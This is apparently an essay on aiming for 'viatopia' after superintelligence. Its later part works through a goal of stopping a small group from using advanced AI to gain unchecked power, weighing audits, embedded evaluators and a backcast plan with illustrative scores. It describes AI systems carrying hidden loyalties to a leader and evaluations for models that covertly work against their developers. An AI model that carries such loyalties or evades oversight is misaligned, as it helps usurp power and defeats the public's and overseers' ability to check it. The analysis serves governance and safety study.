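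If they are wrong and good futures are easy to reach, survival becomes the higher priority. Suppose surviving futures are on average 90 per cent as good as the best. Removing the risks to survival would add 18 per cent of the best feasible value, while perfecting the futures that follow would add 8 per cent. By MacAskill's definition, today's world would already be a viatopia, with an expected value of 72 per cent of the best feasible. People could concentrate on preventing disasters and fix other problems as they arose.

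Even if they are right, humanity won't necessarily miss the target. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. The outcome then depends on whether anyone will be trying to reach the best futures and able to correct their course, which is a good argument for aiming at a viatopia.

### Recognising a viatopia

In the forum discussion of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The formal definition of viatopia makes his question harder to answer, because judging whether a society is halfway to the best feasible outcome requires some idea of what that outcome is worth.

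Comparing two options is easier because it doesn't always require knowing which future is best. For example, a country where scientists can publish their doubts about an AI system is better able to discover a mistake than one that imprisons them for doing so. Such comparisons are often enough to choose between two laws, but not when the items on MacAskill's list conflict, as when a faster route to abundance brings a greater risk of catastrophe.

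The condition that better arguments should win is the hardest to check. Wei Dai objected in the same discussion that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that solving this would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, convincing enough for everyone to accept. That standard is too high, since courts and universities correct some of their errors without agreeing on a theory of reasoning. But if AI systems become far more persuasive than people, arguments may win because the best AI is promoting them.

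Wiblin asked MacAskill whether viatopia was a vacuous idea, since everybody would like to be well placed to reach a good future. MacAskill answered that he intended it as a framework for organising thought, but that it still changes what people should do. A utopian might give an AI system his favourite moral theory and hand over control. Someone who deals with problems one at a time might rush to build AI that cures diseases. Someone aiming for viatopia would refuse to hand over control and accept waiting longer for cures to avoid being locked into a bad future.

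The idea of viatopia rules out some plans but leaves a very wide choice. A commenter called Simon thought ordinary markets might be the best route to viatopia, provided governments prevented monopoly and taxed harmful side effects. Ord replied that even a perfect market guarantees only that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. One person could own nearly everything while eight billion lived in misery, and that outcome would still meet this condition. Simon agreed that redistribution was essential. Both could say they were aiming for viatopia, but the term gives little guidance on policies such as tax rates.

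### Who would be aiming

A reader of Forethought's newsletter complained about the "usual ambiguous use of 'we'" and thought that people would already have agreed on where to go if they could. A few companies and governments now make most of the important decisions about advanced AI. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticises technologists who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Such a person could easily adopt the language of viatopia and offer to lead everyone there.

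Mathers noticed that MacAskill's essay did not mention concentrated power or wealth, but MacAskill has since made power one of his main questions. Wiblin (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, reports that MacAskill wants to know how widely a viatopia should spread power, who should have it, and how and when people should make major decisions. MacAskill compares the task to the convention that wrote the American constitution, which set out how to make decisions and left most of them to later generations. The convention is also a warning, because the delegates were all men, many of them owned slaves, and they agreed to protect the slave trade for 20 years.

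MacAskill favours spreading power widely because he thinks that any single ruler probably has the wrong values, that the people who reach supreme power are often among the worst, and that they then stop hearing objections. Others who worry about extinction want fewer people in charge, because each additional group with dangerous technology might misuse it.

He would rather have a coalition of democracies build superintelligence than the United States alone, because the members are unlikely to all become authoritarian. If each of five countries independently had a one in five chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all five doing so would be one in 3,125. But the same technology might weaken democracy in all five at once. People outside the coalition would also have no vote in it, so "we" would still not include most of humanity.

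### Whether open options are neutral

MacAskill wants people with very different values to be able to aim for viatopia together. Waiting suits those who are unsure what is best, or who expect to gain from further argument. But someone who believes God has already revealed how to live has less reason to wait, and a patient who will die before new treatments arrive has a strong reason not to.

The societal primary goods are not neutral either. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that some conservative and religious views hold that technological progress could destroy virtuous or spiritually enlightened ways of living. An environmentalist may prefer that nobody ever has the power to mine other planets. Such people would regard some of MacAskill's goods as dangers.

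A society that wants to keep its options open has to stop anyone from closing them, which requires at least one rule that is very hard to change. *Mapping Positive Visions* suggests treating this rule like a constitution, which people can amend only with broad agreement. That is a sensible compromise, but the rule still works against people who want to convert the world to one faith. Supporters of viatopia should probably admit that they are defending a liberal value, and argue for it on the ground that it makes mistakes easier to correct.

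Tristan Katz worried about the word "positive" for a different reason. He thought attractive visions could mislead readers about the danger of superintelligence, and that the priority should be to delay it until people can make it safe. Jonas Hallgren answered that delay may not be possible and that people often act more readily on something they want than on a warning. A positive vision can include a delay, and MacAskill's proposals for keeping options open include slowing the development of superintelligence.

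### Visions without a transition

*Mapping Positive Visions* sorts proposals for a good future after AGI into five groups. It reviews published ideas rather than polling opinion, and it acknowledges that these ideas come almost entirely from analytic philosophy and the AI safety and effective altruism communities.

| Vision | How it would work | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation through abundance | AI makes people so rich, and bargains so cheap, that fighting no longer pays | Nobody gains overwhelming power first |
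| Liberal pluralism | Communities live by their own values and let people leave | Somebody can enforce the right to leave |
| Waypoints | Society keeps its options open while it reflects | The institutions that protect the options do not close them |
| Cosmic bargain | Humanity accepts a limited share of the universe from more powerful AI systems | The AI systems have a reason to keep the deal |
| Extrapolated preferences | AI works out what people would want on reflection | The AI's answer is faithful to them |

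The survey finds that most of these visions describe a world that is already stable and say little about the transition to it, when AI is improving quickly, the new institutions do not exist yet and power can still be seized. For example, governments may benefit from cooperating once everyone is rich, but a government that expects this could still decide to take as much as it can beforehand.

*Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* reaches a similar conclusion. One of the workshop's organisers had still seen no especially plausible path on which AGI would respect human interests, and described the best available plan as "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario by the team behind the earlier forecast AI 2027, is an exception. Tremlett (2026), in *AI 2040*, describes the scenario as a best guess at how humanity should handle the creation of superintelligence.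 In the replies, one reader wondered who such scenarios are for.

Viatopia does not fully escape the survey's criticism. Although it is an intermediate stage, it is also a society that already has superintelligence under control, and people need a route to it. Arel (2025) begins work on that route in *Viatopia and Buy-In* by mapping the groups whose support viatopia would need. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists ways to delay events that could force civilisation onto one path, starting with preventing autocracy after AGI. MacAskill also suggests making commitments explicitly temporary. For instance, governments could agree that any claim to resources on the Moon or the asteroids lapses after 20 years unless they renew it. They could sign that treaty without agreeing on how those resources should eventually be used.

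## The methods applied to one goal for advanced AI

MacAskill and many people who reject his idea of viatopia could agree that no small group should use advanced AI to gain lasting, unchecked power. A group is small here if its members could meet in one room, as a company's directors or a president's inner circle could. Its power is lasting if nobody can expect to end it within a generation, and unchecked if no court, parliament, army or strike can block the group's decisions.

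Forethought takes three dangers from an analysis of AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Someone could make AI systems loyal to one leader instead of an institution, hide a loyalty in them that nobody can detect, or give only a few people access to the systems that are best at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. In the past, anyone who seized a country needed thousands of people to carry out orders. The August 1991 coup attempt in the Soviet Union failed partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, an order that machines trained to obey would not have refused.

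The thresholds, scores, weights, probabilities and future milestones in this worked case are all illustrative.

### Two reasons put through Lee's tests

A supporter of the goal might give two reasons:

- Nobody could correct the group's mistakes.
- Advanced AI would free rulers from needing other people's cooperation, which has restrained them so far.

Both reasons are serious and concern the right people, so they pass the tests of seriousness and referential relevance. The first reason fails the test of causal independence because it mostly repeats the goal: "unchecked" already means that nobody can overrule the group. The supporter has to replace it with a claim that could be false, such as that rulers nobody can remove make worse mistakes and persist in them longer.

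The new version is causally relevant, and there is evidence for it. In 1959 the Chinese defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed him and continued the policy, and tens of millions of people died in the famine. One case is weak evidence, but the economist Amartya Sen observed that democracies with a free press hardly ever have famines.

The second reason is also causally relevant, as the events of 1991 suggest. Its empirical truth is less certain because it is a forecast. AI agents can finish a day's programming, but they cannot yet run a police force. By Bell's standard, it may still be reasonable to believe the forecast for now. Causal independence needs care because the companies that make this forecast are also building the systems that would make it true, so they can't fairly use it as a reason to put themselves in charge.

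Both reasons also need an explicit value premise to connect them to the goal, which is that people should be able to remove their rulers, even competent ones. Someone who cares more about order could accept all the facts and reject this premise, and the supporter can't answer them using the tests. The tests did expose a circular reason that sounds convincing and separate a forecast from a moral claim, though a careful opponent might have done the same without them.

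### Criteria, indicators and thresholds

| Criterion | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Divided control | Smallest number of governments or companies that together command half the world's AI computing power | Five |
| Outside scrutiny | Share of the most capable models, including unreleased ones, that outsiders test for hidden loyalties and report on publicly | All |
| Power to stop | Time a court needs, in a yearly drill, to shut down a system against its operator's wishes | One day |

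For a project that several governments run together, the first indicator is the number of governments that would have to agree before anyone could use the project's systems.

Choosing indicators makes the goal easier to criticize. Once the table specifies "one day", a critic can object that a coup may be over in an afternoon, or that five companies might all obey the same president, so that the first indicator would look satisfactory while one person held the power. Both objections would be easy to miss in a debate about "accountability". But the method gives no reason to choose five rather than four, so that number depends entirely on whoever filled in the table.

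### Three arrangements under two sets of weights

In **one international project**, several governments build the most capable systems together. Inspectors then have one place to watch, and the members can promise to share the benefits. But Forethought warns that whoever controls such a project might gradually become something like a world government.

**Competing companies under outside audit.** Several companies stay at roughly the same level while outsiders examine their models. No company has the best systems to itself, but each has a reason to hurry and to hide things from its rivals.

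**Slower development.** Governments agree to limit the pace of AI development, for example by requiring safety tests for any AI used to develop AI, or by capping the number of new chips or power stations each year. This gives courts and parliaments time to adapt, but a country that cheats could get far ahead.

The table scores each arrangement from 0 to 100, where 50 just meets the threshold. The totals are weighted sums, with the weights listed in the order of the criteria. The first set of weights suits someone who mainly fears a single centre of power, and the second suits someone who mainly fears secrecy and mistakes that nobody can stop.

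| Arrangement (illustrative scores) | Divided control | Outside scrutiny | Power to stop | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International project | 35 | 80 | 60 | 49 | 63 |
| Audited companies | 75 | 45 | 40 | 62 | 49 |
| Slower development | 55 | 60 | 75 | 60 | 65 |

Audited companies drop from first under the first set of weights to last under the second. If the thresholds apply before the weights, slower development ranks first under both sets, because the other two each score below 50 on at least one criterion.

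The calculation draws attention to slower development as a compromise. It comes first or a close second whichever fear a person has, but two people arguing about companies against an international project could easily overlook it. Otherwise, the totals mostly reflect the judgments used to produce them. Whoever gave audited companies 75 for divided control already believed that competition protects people. If that score were 71, slower development would come first under both sets of weights, and nobody can judge divided control to within four points.

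### A probability that no panel can supply

The scores assume that each arrangement works as intended. Suppose that slower development earns its 65 points under the second set of weights only if the agreement holds, and 15 if a country cheats and gets far ahead. If *p* is the probability that the agreement holds, then

> expected total = 65*p* + 15(1 − *p*) = 15 + 50*p*

This exceeds the 49 points for audited companies only if *p* is above 68 per cent.

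A Delphi panel could supply an average for *p*, but its members would have little to base their answers on. No country has ever joined an agreement to slow down AI, and precedents from other fields conflict. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly built an enormous programme to make them. Yet in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and more than 60 years later only nine do. Panellists will give a lower number if they think of the biological weapons treaty than if they think of nuclear weapons.

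Forethought argues that each country has a reason to speed up while the other waits, but that leaders who are already powerful have little wish to risk a new world order, and that spies would probably notice cheating early enough for the other side to respond. The last two points are good reasons to think that cooperation is possible, but they don't establish how likely it is. Nobody could tell from the outcome which panellists were right either, because an agreement that held would be consistent with an estimate of 40 per cent as well as one of 90.

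The break-even figure is still useful because the two sides can argue about whether the chance is above or below two in three more easily than they can agree on an exact probability. But it also depends on an invented score, and would fall to 47 per cent if a broken agreement scored 35 points instead of 15. A full comparison would also need the chance that somebody captures the international project and the chance that companies deceive their auditors.

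A government that can't estimate these probabilities can start with steps that help under all three arrangements. Each arrangement needs outsiders who can examine the most capable models, whether a company or an international project owns them.

### Outside scrutiny in December 2026

The broadest measure so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026 by the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026) lists its four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: controls inside each company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal requirements. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors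 by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord addresses a different danger from the one in this case. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as wanting controls so that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways", but a director who ordered a model to break into a ministry would expect that access. The four layers also cover companies but not the government's own use of AI, even though the small group could be a president's inner circle. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that oversees the accord.

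Anthropic has gone further than the accord. In October it began to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto publication of their findings. But it can redact them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say that evidence was missing, but readers cannot check that evidence.

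OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to that. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December, and OpenAI approves which of them take part and decides whether they may see more. They cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's work on those models would count as zero on the scrutiny indicator, even though they are the models a small group could most easily keep for itself.

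According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months looking for models that try to subvert human control. OpenAI describes the task as finding out whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). The work is valuable, but a model that faithfully helped its developers seize power would pass this evaluation.

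### Working back from 2035

Suppose all three thresholds must be met in 2035. Working back from there gives these milestones:

- **2033:** An international agreement lets inspectors examine leading models in every member country, which leaves two years for drills and repairs.
- **2030:** National laws give assessors access to unreleased models and give courts the power to shut systems down. Governments can then promise one another inspections that they are able to carry out.
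- **2028:** Assessors have examined every leading company by a common standard, so legislators know which powers are missing.

The steps due in 2027 follow from these:

1. By 31 January, the accord's minimum standards include a rule that no executive can change a leading model's instructions alone or without leaving a record.
2. By 30 June, auditors at all the companies that train leading models look for hidden loyalties as well as disobedience, and examine at least one unreleased model each. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027, which is a chance to renegotiate the ban on publishing.
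3. By 30 September, a committee of legislators from more than one party receives the reports without redactions.
4. By 31 December, several governments sign an interim agreement on inspections, with an expiry date.

The sign of failure is that at least one of these companies still has no published audit of an unreleased model at the end of 2027. Legislators would then stop relying on promises and begin work on a law.

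Someone outside the company has to judge whether such a sign has appeared. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two well-informed organisations can therefore disagree about whether a warning threshold has been crossed.

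Backcasting contributed more here than the scores did. Working back from the goal shows that present audits mostly look for disobedient models, and that someone has to correct this before legislators can write a sensible law. However, the 2035 date and the intervals between milestones are only guesses.

### Years instead of decades

Backcasting usually covers decades, but this plan has only eight years, which is short even for ordinary diplomacy. Forethought recommends Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, as an example. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. An AI agreement that took the same nine years would have had to start in 2024 to be in force by 2033.

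The plan may have even less time than its dates suggest. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the plan assumed the older pace, then at twice that pace the progress it expected between the start of 2027 and the start of 2035 would be complete by the start of 2031, two years before the inspectors arrive. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. If that is right, the outcome may be decided before the plan reaches its later milestones.

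A better remedy for this than shortening every interval is to tie the steps to events instead of years, as some planners do with tipping points. Shorter intervals don't solve the problem because legislatures and courts don't speed up when AI does. For example, companies could agree not to let AI systems run AI research without human approval until outsiders have tested those systems for hidden loyalties. The rule would apply whether the systems arrived in 2027 or 2034. It would still need an independent judge, as the disagreement over Anthropic's threshold shows.

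Event-based steps do not restore the time that backcasting normally allows for finding mistakes and building support. Slower development, one of the plan's three arrangements, may therefore also be the only way to have the other two ready in time.

### Who would object

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, would probably object to a new law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks treated the accord as completing the task, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". If Sacks prevailed, the plan would have no response if the sign of failure appeared. One compromise is a law that applies only if audits are missing, since the accord leaves room for later legislation.

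The companies would object to sharing unredacted reports. Anthropic says its redactions protect information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern when speed is part of the danger. That is a reason to limit who reads the full evidence, but some people outside the company should still see it. OpenAI already lets a committee of its foundation's board see Transluce's complete findings, and the plan would add readers who do not answer to the company.

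Some safety researchers think the current audits are too weak. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. Lowering the illustrative scrutiny score for audited companies from 45 to 30 to reflect Von Arx's criticism would reduce their total under the first set of weights from 62 to 59, below the total for slower development.

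The Chinese government would object to an international project that left China out. Including China might raise the project's score for divided control from 35 to 55. The project would then meet every threshold and win under the second set of weights, with 67 points. Forethought considers such a project politically infeasible at present, but points out that Britain and France became allies after centuries of war.

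A patient waiting for a new treatment would object that none of the criteria counts the harm from delay, so the comparison implicitly gives the patient's interest a weight of zero. Suppose we give the speed of new cures a weight of 0.3 and scale down the second set of weights to total 0.7. Suppose also that the international project scores 50 for speed, audited companies 90 and slower development 20. Audited companies then rise from last to first with a total of 61.3, the international project gets 59.1, and slower development drops from first to last with 51.5.

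People who fear extinction more than tyranny might reject the goal and prefer one small group in control. Changing the weights would not resolve their objection, because they reject the premise that people should always be able to remove their rulers. They might accept a version of the goal that allows emergency powers for two years at a time. But a group with unchecked power could ignore the expiry date, so from the first day a court would need the means to shut down the group's systems.
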